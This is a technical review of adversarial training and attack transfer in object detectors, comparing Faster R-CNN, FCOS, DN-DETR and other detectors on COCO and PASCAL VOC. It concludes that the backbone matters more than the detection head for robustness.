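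Other training choices have effects at least this large. On PASCAL VOC, switching Faster R-CNN's optimiser added up to 2.6 points under the classification attack, and adversarially pre-training its backbone, with adjusted training settings, added 13.

The result is also unsurprising because these heads perform similarly without an attack. Winter and colleagues tested ordinary COCO-trained detectors on PASCAL VOC images. With ResNet-50 backbones, Faster R-CNN scored 79.3, FCOS 78.9 and DETR 80.3.

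*COCO-O* (Mao, 2023) found a similar pattern for natural changes in the images, such as a different style of picture. The backbone affected robustness more than the head did, and a DETR-style design didn't improve robustness and may have reduced it. This supports the conclusion about attacks only indirectly, because natural changes aren't chosen to harm a particular detector.

### Does Faster R-CNN place boxes worse under attack?

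Under the regression attack, Faster R-CNN scores 11 points lower than FCOS and 8 points lower than DN-DETR at the strict overlap threshold, which seems to contradict the conclusion that the head matters little.

AP50 can hide errors of this kind. For a square box 100 pixels wide, a prediction shifted sideways by 15 to 33 pixels counts as correct under AP50 but wrong under AP75.

One possible explanation is that Faster R-CNN's head is worse at placing boxes under attack. The second stage corrects the proposals, but the attack may already have displaced them. FCOS and DN-DETR don't depend on an earlier set of boxes in the same way.

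Another is that the regression attack is a different attack on each detector, because each detector has a different box loss. Faster R-CNN's loss measures errors in position and size, and it grows roughly in proportion to them. The original FCOS uses the negative logarithm of the IoU:

$$L_{\mathrm{box}} = -\ln(\mathrm{IoU})$$

Reducing an IoU from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 0.12 to this loss, while reducing one from 0.40 to 0.30 adds 0.29. An attacker trying to raise the total loss therefore gains more by worsening boxes that are already poor. Those boxes would fail the 0.75 threshold anyway, so part of the perturbation has no effect on AP75. DN-DETR's loss combines both kinds of error, and its score falls between the other two. Three detectors are too few to confirm this explanation, but if it is right, the detectors would rank in this order even if all three heads placed boxes equally well.

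The gap also matters less if the attacker can choose among the three attacks. The combined attack reduces FCOS's AP50 to 24.0. AP75 can't be higher than AP50 on the same images, so FCOS's AP75 under that attack is at most 24.0, below the 28.0 in the table.

The real figure is probably much lower. In Carion and colleagues' tests on clean COCO images, AP75 was about 70% of AP50 for both Faster R-CNN and DETR. If that ratio also held under attack, FCOS would have an AP75 of about 17 under the combined attack, and DN-DETR about 19. Faster R-CNN scores 17.0 under the regression attack and would score about 18 under the classification attack. On these rough figures, the three detectors' worst AP75 scores would be nearly the same. Measuring AP75 under all three attacks would show whether they are.

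### The same attack on different losses

Faster R-CNN has the highest score under the combined attack, at 29.3, but this isn't good evidence that it is the most robust. The classification attack lowers its score further, to 25.5, so an attacker would use that instead. For FCOS and DN-DETR, the combined attack is slightly more harmful than the classification attack.

The combined attack was also the weaker of the two against Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, probably because the box losses direct part of the perturbation at moving boxes, and AP50 does not penalise shifts that keep a box's IoU with the ground truth at 0.5 or above.

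A fairer comparison takes the lower of the two AP50 scores for each detector:

| | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower AP50 under the two attacks | 25.5 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| Share of clean AP50 kept | 52% | 52% | 56% |

DN-DETR leads Faster R-CNN by 1.9 points and FCOS by 3.4. Faster R-CNN and FCOS keep the same share of their clean scores under attack, so the difference between them there mostly reflects the difference in their clean scores. An attacker who picked the more harmful attack for each image would lower all three scores further, though not necessarily by equal amounts.

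Even the classification attack isn't identical across detectors. Faster R-CNN's second stage uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. FCOS and DN-DETR use the focal loss, which gives less weight to predictions that are already confident and correct. For the probability p of the correct class, the usual form is

$$L_{\mathrm{focal}} = -(1-p)^2 \ln p$$

apart from a constant weight. Suppose that an image contains a clearly visible car with p = 0.9 and a half-hidden cyclist with p = 0.5. Under cross-entropy, the cyclist's score contributes five times as strong a gradient as the car's. Under the focal loss, it contributes about 100 times as strong a gradient. PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient at each pixel, so wherever the two objects call for opposite changes, the cyclist almost always decides the direction.

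An attack on the focal loss may therefore have little effect in its first steps on confident detections, which matter most for AP. Twenty steps are still enough to suppress them in undefended detectors, whose scores fall to near zero. Each step has less effect on adversarially trained detectors, however, so the attack may run out of steps or perturbation budget before it affects every object. If so, the scores of FCOS and DN-DETR are slightly too high compared with Faster R-CNN's.

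Attacking all three detectors with the same objective would remove this difference. For instance, an attacker could lower the confidence of every output box that overlaps a true object, whatever loss the detector was trained with. Yahn and colleagues have already designed one such objective, AFOG-V, to make objects vanish.

### How much clean accuracy does each detector lose?

Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR by about the same amount, roughly 12 points of AP50. The study's undefended DN-DETR has an AP of 41.4. Carion and colleagues measured an AP50 of 62.4 for a DETR with an AP of 42.0, which suggests an AP50 of about 61 for DN-DETR. After adversarial training, its AP50 is 49.1, about a fifth lower. The standard Faster R-CNN in Carion and colleagues' tests had an AP50 of 61.0, also about 12 points above the adversarially trained version. Both losses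 are estimates, because the undefended detectors were trained on different schedules.

FCOS has the lowest clean score after adversarial training, 2.7 points below Faster R-CNN, but it also tends to score slightly lower on COCO than the other two detectors after ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore may not reduce its clean score more than theirs.

With ordinary backbones, different kinds of detector again lose similar amounts of clean accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, plain adversarial training lowered the clean AP50 of both Faster R-CNN and SSD by between 21 and 22 points, a little over a quarter of their original scores. These losses are larger than those on COCO, but the difference can't be attributed to the backbone alone because the budget was also twice as large.

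Clean accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one kind of detector for adversarial training. A developer who chooses a detector for its clean accuracy can expect to keep most of that advantage after the training, at least among these designs.

### Missed objects, false detections and object size

Li, Chen and Hu found that under attack, most errors by all three trained detectors were missed objects or background mistaken for objects. The detectors confused one class with another less often.

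These errors are consistent with how the class losses work. A classification attack can raise the loss by making the detector miss a dog or detect one that isn't there, so it doesn't have to make the detector mistake a dog for a similar class. Adversarial training reduces both kinds of error, but the same kinds remain the most common.

Lost region proposals therefore don't appear to be Faster R-CNN's main problem, and duplicate boxes don't appear to be DN-DETR's. The detectors make similar errors, which suggests a common cause, perhaps the type of backbone they share.

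Overall scores can still hide differences by object size. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. A typical 640 by 480 pixel image is enlarged to 1067 by 800 before it enters the detector, so a 32-pixel-wide object becomes 53 pixels wide. That object spans fewer than two positions on DN-DETR's single feature map, where positions are 32 pixels apart, but between six and seven on FCOS's finest map, where they are 8 pixels apart.

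Without an attack, the original DETR does better than Faster R-CNN on large objects and worse on small ones, even when the two have the same overall AP. DN-DETR has the same coarse feature map, so its small lead under attack could come mostly from large objects. For a camera that has to detect distant pedestrians, FCOS or Faster R-CNN might then be the better choice despite a lower overall score. The coarse map isn't essential to DETR, though, and later versions such as Deformable DETR use several maps.

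### How far does the result extend?

One detector can't represent a whole family. FCOS has no anchors, so the experiment doesn't test how anchors affect adversarial training. In *LipSSD*'s experiments with VGG backbones, SSD and FCOS differed by more than 12 points under the classification attack on both datasets, although neither was adversarially trained. Single-stage heads also differed by up to 5 points in Zhang and Wang's tests with a shared ResNet-50. Differences within the single-stage family can thus be larger than those Li, Chen and Hu found between the three families.

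Li, Zhu and colleagues left out YOLO detectors because these use custom backbones, for which no adversarially pre-trained versions were available. Training one on ImageNet was beyond the scope of their work. Putting a YOLO head on ResNet-50 would avoid the problem, but the result would no longer be the detector that most people use.

DN-DETR also differs from other DETR-style detectors by training with denoising queries and using ordinary rather than deformable attention in its encoder. The experiment can't show whether its lead comes from set-prediction matching, denoising, attention or focal loss.

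The tests cover only attacks on the losses that the detectors train with. *LipSSD* points out that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective, budget and loss, which may limit protection against other attacks. This matters most for DN-DETR, because its lead is small and its encoder offers another target. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack on encoder attention reduces the AP of undefended DETR models to about 1, with either ResNet-50 or ResNet-101. DN-DETR's lead could disappear if this attack also proved stronger than PGD against an adversarially trained version, and would be more convincing if it didn't.

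The small differences could also be due to chance. Li, Chen and Hu report no repeated runs, so it is unknown how much two trainings of the same detector normally differ. A lead of 1.9 points would be evidence of a real difference if repeated runs differed by 0.3 points, but very weak evidence if they differed by 2.

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the comparison with other detectors. Winter and colleagues adversarially trained Faster R-CNN for 20 epochs and YOLOv3 for 50, with different backbones. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) covers Faster R-CNN, FCOS and YOLOv8, but tests a different defence, against visible patches and patterned clothing.

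Many laboratories could repeat the original experiment. At the training times above, one run of all three detectors takes 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, so five runs of each would take about 19 days. Adding RetinaNet and Deformable DETR, which can both use the same ResNet-50, would help separate the effects of anchors and of the coarse feature map from those of the detector family.

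## How much of the robustness comes from the backbone?

Most of the robustness that training adds over the basic method comes from the backbone. In the COCO experiments by Li, Chen and Hu, an adversarially pre-trained backbone raised robust accuracy by 7 to 9 points for all three kinds of detector. With that backbone, the most and least robust detectors were only 2.5 points apart.

### The training recipe

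Adversarial pre-training means training the backbone as an image classifier on attacked images before building a detector on it. Li, Chen and Hu's recipe starts from such a backbone and has four steps:

1. Take a backbone that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, Li, Zhu and colleagues name the source as a network that Salman and colleagues released in 2020, in a study of whether robust classifiers are better starting points for other tasks.
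2. Replace its classification layer with a new detection head.
3. Train the whole detector on attacked images with "free" adversarial training.
4. Give the backbone a tenth of the head's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. On COCO, the head starts at 0.0001 and the backbone at 0.00001.

The backbone's low learning rate protects the features it has already learned. A new head makes large errors at first, and the resulting gradients could overwrite those features before the head has learned to use them. Carion and colleagues used the same ratio of learning rates when they trained DETR on clean images.

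Free training keeps the recipe's computation manageable. Ten-step PGD training for the same number of epochs would need about 11 times as many gradient computations, which would extend Faster R-CNN's training time on COCO from 34 hours to nearly 16 days. On PASCAL VOC, PGD training brought almost no gain over free training. Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet also takes a lot of computation, but one laboratory can do it once and publish the weights for others to use.

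### What each part of the recipe contributes

Li, Chen and Hu changed one part at a time for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. The scores are AP50 under the classification attack at ε = 8.

| Backbone at the start | How the backbone learns | Robust AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | plain adversarial training | 19.0 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | at the head's full learning rate | 21.2 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | not at all (frozen) | 30.0 |
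| Adversarially pre-trained | at a tenth of the head's learning rate | 32.2 |

The frozen backbone provides the clearest evidence. It had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs, yet its detector scored 11 points higher than one whose ordinary backbone was adversarially trained on detection. Features that resist attacks on classification therefore also help a detector find objects. Fine-tuning the backbone slowly instead of freezing it added another 2.2 points.

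At the full learning rate, almost all of the benefit disappeared, even though the detector trained on attacked images throughout. Adversarial training on PASCAL VOC evidently loses the robust features if it changes them too quickly, and can't rebuild them.

The head still learned from attacked images, so the experiment with the frozen backbone doesn't show that the head's training is unimportant. To find out how much that training matters, one could freeze the same backbone, train the head on clean images only, and attack the resulting detector.

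The 19.0 baseline was trained with the SGD optimiser. With AdamW, which the recipe uses, the ordinary backbone scored 18.3 or 20.0 depending on its starting weights, so the recipe gains between 12 and 14 points.

The robustness gain comes without a loss of clean accuracy. When free training repeated each batch either two or six times, the pre-trained backbone gave a higher clean score than plain adversarial training did. The recipe uses four repeats, which is between these two settings.

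### Why longer training doesn't replace pre-training

Li, Chen and Hu adversarially trained detectors for ten times as long without adversarial pre-training, but this did not close the robustness gap with detectors whose backbones were adversarially pre-trained. Too little training time therefore does not fully explain the disadvantage of ordinary backbones.

A likely reason is the amount of data. The usual PASCAL VOC training set has about 16,000 images, while ImageNet has 1.28 million. Longer training repeats the same objects under new perturbations, while a larger dataset adds new objects, backgrounds and lighting. For example, a backbone trained on dogs with only a few kinds of fur may learn to resist attacks on images of those dogs without learning features that remain stable for other dogs.

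The results on COCO fit this explanation. COCO has about 118,000 training images, seven times as many as PASCAL VOC, and the pre-trained backbone raised Faster R-CNN's robust accuracy by 6.9 points on COCO instead of 13.2. But the perturbation budget was also half as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Adversarial pre-training on only 16,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images would be a better test. If data is the main reason, most of the benefit should disappear.

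Without an adversarially pre-trained backbone, plain adversarial training still recovered about 19 points for both Faster R-CNN and SSD on PASCAL VOC. Li, Zhu and colleagues write that successful adversarial training of detectors requires such a backbone, which is true only if "successful" means reaching the best known scores.

### Do all kinds of detector benefit equally?

On PASCAL VOC, SSD seems to benefit less than Faster R-CNN from the pre-trained backbone and adjusted settings. Under the classification attack, these changes raised SSD's score from 20.7 to 25.2, a gain of 4.5 points, which is about a third of Faster R-CNN's 13.2-point gain.

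Li, Chen and Hu attribute SSD's smaller benefit to resolution, since its input had less than a sixth as many pixels as Faster R-CNN's. A bird 60 pixels wide in Faster R-CNN's input might be only 18 pixels wide in SSD's, and a robust backbone can't restore detail lost in resizing. The difference therefore doesn't show that single-stage detectors in general benefit less.

The backbones probably differed as well. Faster R-CNN had a ResNet-50, while SSD normally uses VGG16, an older network without the shortcut connections that let information skip layers. *LipSSD* notes that the original MTD experiments on PASCAL VOC used SSD with VGG16, and Li, Chen and Hu re-evaluated that line of defences. If their SSD also had a VGG16, the two gains come from different pre-trained networks as well as different detectors.

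The COCO experiment removes both problems by using the same backbone and image size for all three detectors. The table shows AP50 under the classification attack at ε = 4, after adversarial training of the whole detector. The first and third rows are calculated from the gains that Li, Chen and Hu report.

| Backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
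| Adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| Adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt-T | 32.4 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

Adversarial pre-training of ResNet-50 added 6.9 points for Faster R-CNN, 7.5 for FCOS and 9.3 for DN-DETR. FCOS, a single-stage detector, gained slightly more than Faster R-CNN, so SSD's small gain on PASCAL VOC is probably due more to its resolution or backbone than to its single-stage design. FCOS has no anchors, though, so SSD's anchors could also have limited its gain.

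DN-DETR gained the most, possibly because its encoder and decoder have to learn from scratch which parts of the image belong together. That may be easier if the features stay stable under attack. But its gain was only 1.8 points larger than FCOS's, and the next row of the table gives reason to doubt that this advantage lasts.

### A better backbone matters more than a different head

ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from vision transformers, such as combining information over a wider area in each layer. In classifier form, it has about 29 million parameters, only slightly more than ResNet-50's 26 million. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T added 6.9 points for Faster R-CNN, 6.5 for FCOS and 4.3 for DN-DETR. All three gains are well above the 2.5 points that separate the three heads on ResNet-50.

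With ConvNeXt-T, the three detectors are within 0.7 points of each other, and DN-DETR no longer leads. Its advantage on ResNet-50 may have been due to chance, or it may depend on how that backbone and head interact. Either way, it doesn't look like a general benefit of set-prediction matching.

Replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust ConvNeXt-T raises the three scores by 13.8, 14.0 and 13.6 points. This strongly suggests that the head has little influence on how much a detector benefits from a better backbone, although the evidence is limited to three heads and two backbones, with no repeated runs.

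The swap also doesn't show what makes ConvNeXt-T better. Its layers differ from ResNet-50's, and its adversarial pre-training was a separate run that may have worked better. It is also a more accurate classifier on clean images, so a detector that uses it should score higher before any attack. Comparing the share of clean accuracy that each detector keeps under attack would help separate robustness from general accuracy.

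### Moving computation from the head to the backbone

Li, Chen and Hu used these results to redesign the detectors. They made the heads lighter and used the saved computation in the backbone. The resulting detectors had the highest robust accuracy reported at the time.

Some detectors have a lot of computation that could be moved from the detection head to the backbone. FCOS passes each of its five feature maps through two stacks of four convolutional layers, one for classes and one for boxes. At an image size of 1333 by 800, a rough calculation gives about 105 billion multiplications for the two stacks and 87 billion for the entire ResNet-50 backbone. Halving the computation in the stacks would make room for a backbone that uses about 60% more.

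Designers have usually judged such trade-offs by clean accuracy. A larger head may be worthwhile on clean images, where it receives accurate features, but much less so under attack, where the features it receives are already distorted. The detector with the best clean accuracy for a given amount of computation may therefore not have the best robust accuracy.

A smaller head might also give attackers less to exploit in DETR-style detectors, but this is uncertain. The encoder that Jayasundara and colleagues attack is part of the head, and their attack makes undefended detectors fail whether the backbone is small or large. But every perturbation passes through the backbone before reaching the encoder, so a robust backbone might weaken this attack too.

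### Do errors grow with depth?

Li, Chen and Hu explain the backbone's importance by the way errors grow inside a network. A perturbation starts as a tiny change to the pixels. Each layer can enlarge the change it receives, so the features may be badly distorted by the time they reach the head. In a simple model, the error after n layers is

$$e_n = e_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

where e₀ is the size of the perturbation and g is the growth factor of a layer.

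Suppose a backbone has 50 layers, the head has 10, and every layer enlarges the error by 5%. The backbone multiplies the error by 11.5 and the head by 1.6, for a total of about 19. If training reduces the growth to 1% per layer in the head alone, the total is still about 13. If it does so in the backbone alone, the total falls further, to 2.7, simply because the backbone has more layers.

However, this model ignores the order of the layers. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so ten robust layers at the start of a network would help exactly as much as ten at the end. If early layers matter more than late ones, there must be another reason. One possibility is that an early layer makes two patterns so similar that no later layer can distinguish them.

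Li, Chen and Hu tested their explanation with classifiers on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's classes. As they expected, accuracy under attack was much higher with robust early layers (38.56%) than when only the later layers were robust (9.88%).

The test supports the explanation for detectors only indirectly. The later layers of a classifier are ordinary feature layers, whereas a detection head may contain a proposal stage, anchors or a transformer. A classifier also makes a single prediction for the whole image, while a detector can miss one object and still detect the rest.

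Detectors also use features from different depths. SSD takes its finest feature map from the tenth layer of VGG16 and its coarser maps from deeper layers. If error growth with depth were the main factor, attacks should do relatively less harm to small objects, because SSD detects them on the finest map. Zhang and Wang found that small objects were particularly difficult to detect after adversarial training, but this could also be because they have fewer pixels and fewer matching anchors. It would be more informative to measure the share of clean accuracy kept under attack at each object size.

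### A more direct test in a detector

*LipSSD* tests the idea of error growth in an actual detector by limiting how much almost every layer can amplify a change in its input. On KITTI, LipSSD's AP50 under the regression attack was 70.4 at a budget of 1 and 48.9 at a budget of 3, while an ordinary SSD scored 27.5 and 7.0. Tripling the budget cut LipSSD's score by about 30% and the ordinary SSD's by about 75%.

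The layers that predict boxes have no such limit in LipSSD, yet the detector resists attacks on the box loss far better than an ordinary SSD does. The protection therefore most likely comes from more stable features in the backbone and the extra layers after it.

Another experiment in the same work points the same way. It varied a parameter τ, called the temperature, in the classification loss of SLipSSD, the version with looser limits:

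$$L_{\mathrm{cls}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tau f(x),\,y\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss and f(x) is the vector of class scores. With a low τ, the network has to score the correct class far above the others to reach a low loss. A small change to the image is then less likely to push another class above the correct one, but the network classifies fewer clean images correctly.

A lower temperature also made the detector more robust to the regression attack, even though the box loss stayed the same throughout. Clean accuracy fell again. *LipSSD* suggests that the class loss changes the features the backbone learns, and that these features also improve the box predictions. This is plausible, but AP50 also depends on class scores, so part of the improvement could come from class predictions that stay more accurate under an attack on the boxes.

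Neither experiment fully separates the backbone from the head, because LipSSD also limits the layers that predict classes. The detector equivalent of the ImageNet-100 test would be to limit only the backbone, and then only the head.

Developers can't yet combine the limits with the recipe, because the limits rule out ordinary pre-trained weights. The LipSSD detector loses 22 points of clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC. The paper *LipSSD* suggests that pre-training a backbone with these limits on ImageNet might help. That would fit the recipe's lesson that PASCAL VOC's roughly 16,000 training images are too few to learn features that are both accurate and stable.

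### Backbones without adversarial pre-training

Some backbones resist attacks slightly better than others even when trained only on clean images. If robustness always carried over from backbone to detector, these small differences should carry over too.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared eight ResNet-50 backbones with identical layers. One was trained on ImageNet with labels, and the other seven on the same images without labels, for instance by learning to recognise that two crops come from the same picture. As classifiers, the eight lost between 46% and 57% of their accuracy under a range of attacks.

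Çağatan and colleagues then froze each backbone, built a Faster R-CNN on it and trained the detector to find people. The detectors scored between 86.1 and 88.4 on clean images and between 13.1 and 22.0 under attack. Their ranking under attack bore little relation to the backbones' ranking on ImageNet. VICReg was among the most robust backbones as a classifier, with a loss of 48%, but its detector lost 84%. SwAV lost the most as a classifier, at 57%, but its detector was among the better ones, with a loss of 76%.

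They suggest that the parts specific to detection may override the robustness of the backbone. This is compatible with the results of Li, Chen and Hu, despite the apparent contradiction. None of the eight backbones had adversarial training, so the differences between them were small, and the heads never trained on attacked images. The attack on the detectors also used visible patches instead of small changes to every pixel. A backbone's modest advantage can easily disappear under these conditions, while the large advantage from adversarial pre-training remains when the detector's head also trains on attacked images.

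The same study supports one part of the recipe. When Çağatan and colleagues adapted the backbones to new classification tasks, those trained without labels kept their advantage if their weights stayed frozen, but lost much of it if all the weights could change. Li, Chen and Hu saw the same loss in Faster R-CNN when they trained the backbone at the full learning rate.

Detectors with the same backbone also appear to share weaknesses. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that, when placed on the road, make the 3D detectors of self-driving cars detect objects that aren't there. Posters made for one detector worked better on another if both had the same backbone.

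### Foundation models as backbones

Mao found that using the largest general-purpose vision models as backbones made detectors much more robust to natural changes in images. This robustness doesn't extend to attacks, as AFOG-V showed on an undefended DINO detector with the billion-parameter EVA backbone.

DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer trained without labels and unrelated to the DINO detector, has the same weakness. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that it is extremely vulnerable even to attacks that use no information about the final task and are designed only to distort its features as much as possible. Such an attack could harm a detector, a classifier and a depth estimator that all use DINOv2. The paper's defence adds ten learned vectors to the transformer's input and trains them on only 1,600 ImageNet images, far fewer than adversarial pre-training of a whole network requires.

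Another approach is to make the general-purpose model robust once, so that everything built on it benefits. *Robust CLIP*, which the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes, does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It trains the image encoder so that its features for an attacked image stay close to the original encoder's features for the clean image:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

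Here φ is the encoder being trained and φ_orig is a fixed copy of the original. The loss doesn't use labels or boxes, so the training doesn't depend on what the encoder will be used for.

In Li, Chen and Hu's ablation, most of the gain was present with a frozen ResNet-50, which suggests that detectors could become more robust without any change to the backbone. This would be especially useful for systems that keep their encoder frozen. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that adversarially training the frozen encoder in PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, would require retraining the whole system. It proposes processing the image before it reaches the encoder, and tests this on tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation, but not on object detection.

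A short search found no detector from 2025 or 2026 with an adversarially trained vision transformer or foundation model as its backbone. Such a backbone may offer the largest potential gain in robust accuracy, but it seems nobody has tested this. It also seems untested whether the three kinds of head would stay as close in robust accuracy as they are with ConvNeXt-T.

Sharing a backbone also creates a security risk. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) studies attackers who download a public encoder and use it to prepare images that fool classifiers built on it, even after fine-tuning. Detectors built on public weights could face the same threat. Li, Chen and Hu already tested their detectors against an attacker who knows more than this, because their adaptive attacks use the complete detector's weights.

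## Does the training carry over to other attacks and other detectors?

Training on one attack also protects a detector against others, at least when the attacker computes the attack images on a different detector or on an older copy of the same one. The main evidence is the benchmark that Winter and colleagues released in February 2026. They attacked seven undefended detectors, mostly with images made on other detectors, and then trained two of them, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, on attacked images. Their results are much weaker evidence about adaptive attacks, which target the trained detector itself, because the test images seem to have been made before the detectors were trained.

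### Four attacks and two additional scores

All seven detectors learned from COCO, and the tests use PASCAL VOC images. Each of the four attacks alters the whole image:

- OSFD weakens the features that matter most to a detector and strengthens those around them, which creates many false detections.
- EBAD aims for wrong labels. It computes a perturbation on several detectors at once and uses the loss of one of them, the "victim", to adjust how much each contributes.
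- CAA also aims for wrong labels and exploits context, such as which objects usually appear together.
- Phantom Sponges adds one fixed pattern to every image to create phantom objects.

The attacks have different perturbation budgets. OSFD changes pixel values by at most 7, and EBAD by at most 10, 30 or 50, depending on the version. CAA's settings of 10 and 30 limit only a single step, and its finished perturbations reach 44 and 56 on average. The benchmark therefore shows how different detectors perform under the same attack, but not which attack is strongest at an equal budget.

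Besides AP50, Winter and colleagues use two scores that help distinguish errors in finding objects from errors in labelling them. AP_loc is AP50 with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label doesn't count as an error. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. If a detector finds eight of ten cars but labels two of them as buses, all eight count as correct for AP_loc, while the CSR is 6/10. If it also reports fifty confident boxes on empty road, AP_loc falls but the CSR stays the same. Missed cars also lower the CSR, so it doesn't measure labelling alone.

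### How well attacks transfer to undefended detectors

The table shows what percentage of its clean AP50 each undefended detector loses. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN to also outline objects. Swin-T and Swin-L are a small and a large version of the same vision transformer. EBAD attacks YOLOv3 here with a budget of 30, but it also uses Faster R-CNN to compute the perturbation.

| Detector | Backbone | OSFD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on Faster R-CNN | OSFD made on Mask R-CNN | EBAD |
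|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 72.5 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 39.0 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 53.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 17.1 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 12.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 4.5 |

OSFD images made on YOLOv3 harm Faster R-CNN and DETR almost as much as YOLOv3 itself. They cut DETR's AP50 by about nine tenths, to about 8, while DINO, the one modern DETR-style detector in the benchmark, keeps about 65. Both detectors are transformer-based, so only the DINO result supports Winter and colleagues' conclusion that current attacks transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to transformer-based ones.

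### Why does DINO resist these attacks?

Set-prediction matching can't be the whole explanation, because DETR uses it too. A Swin backbone isn't enough either, since Mask R-CNN with Swin-T loses 85.5% of its AP50 on the OSFD images made on YOLOv3. Under EBAD, the convolutional YOLOX does better than DETR and Mask R-CNN. Resistance to EBAD seems to correlate more with how new and accurate a detector is than with whether it uses a transformer.

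Results from Jayasundara and colleagues suggest that the size or training of DINO's backbone matters more than its head. With a ResNet-50 backbone, DINO's AP on COCO falls from 49.2 to 17.8 on AFOG images made for the ResNet-50 DETR, and their own attention attack transfers even better. DINO with Swin-L holds up much better against transfer attacks. Five older attacks, computed on substitute models with twice AFOG's usual budget, lowered its AP from 56.8 to between 42.3 and 50.7. The same attacks lowered the ResNet-50 DETR's AP from 42.1 to between 12.7 and 28.6.

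These comparisons still change several things at once. The attacks on the ResNet-50 DINO came from a detector in the same family with the same type of backbone, which makes transfer easier. The Swin-L version has 217 million parameters, more than four times as many as the ResNet-50 one. Running OSFD on a DINO with ResNet-50 and on an original DETR with Swin-L could separate the two explanations.

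DINO's apparent strength also depends on which detector was used to make the attack images. OSFD images made on Mask R-CNN with Swin-T reduced its AP50 by 40.2%, compared with 15.4% for those made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. Images made on another detector with Swin-L might reduce it further, but the benchmark includes none, nor any made on a DETR-style detector. *AdvSerial* (2026) found that the success of visible patches depends strongly on the direction of transfer. Patches made on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, while patches made on YOLO detectors succeeded against Deformable DETR between 16 and 62% of the time.

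Resistance to transferred images does not protect DINO from an attacker who has its weights. When Jayasundara and colleagues attacked the Swin-L version directly, its AP fell to 1.4. A limited search found no 2026 attack that lowers AP nearly this far with images made on a detector with a different backbone.

### Changing the head and the backbone separately

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) tested how attacks transfer between undefended detectors. They used Faster R-CNN and the single-stage RetinaNet, each with several backbones, which separates the effect of the head from that of the backbone. They attacked 1,000 street scenes from the BDD100K driving dataset, using PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 16. The table shows AP for four of the detectors. PVT is another vision transformer.

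| Detector tested | Clean | Images made on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Images made on RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Images made on Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Images made on RetinaNet, PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 18.4 | 11.8 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 10.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 14.8 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 | 0.0 |

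Adversarial images made on RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone harm Faster R-CNN with the same backbone almost as much as images made on that Faster R-CNN itself, even though RetinaNet has no proposal stage. Images made on a Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone leave the ResNet-50 version with more than half of its accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer than the detection head. A backup detector with a different head but the same backbone would therefore give little protection.

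The head also matters. Images made on RetinaNet do more damage to detectors with other backbones than images made on Faster R-CNN do. With ResNet-50 as the source backbone, Faster R-CNN with Swin-T scores 11.5 on the RetinaNet images and 17.0 on the Faster R-CNN images, while RetinaNet with PVT scores 7.5 and 12.8. The same happens with the deeper ResNet-101. One possible reason is that training code usually blocks some gradients at Faster R-CNN's proposal stage, so an attack can't use them. RetinaNet's loss also covers every anchor in the image, which may spread the attack more widely.

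A shared backbone doesn't guarantee transfer either. Chen and colleagues also attacked Mask2Former, which outlines objects using DETR-style queries and had a Swin-T backbone in this study. Those images left Faster R-CNN with Swin-T at 22.4, the least damage from any of the eleven models. This attack was also the least effective on its own target, so the images may have been weak.

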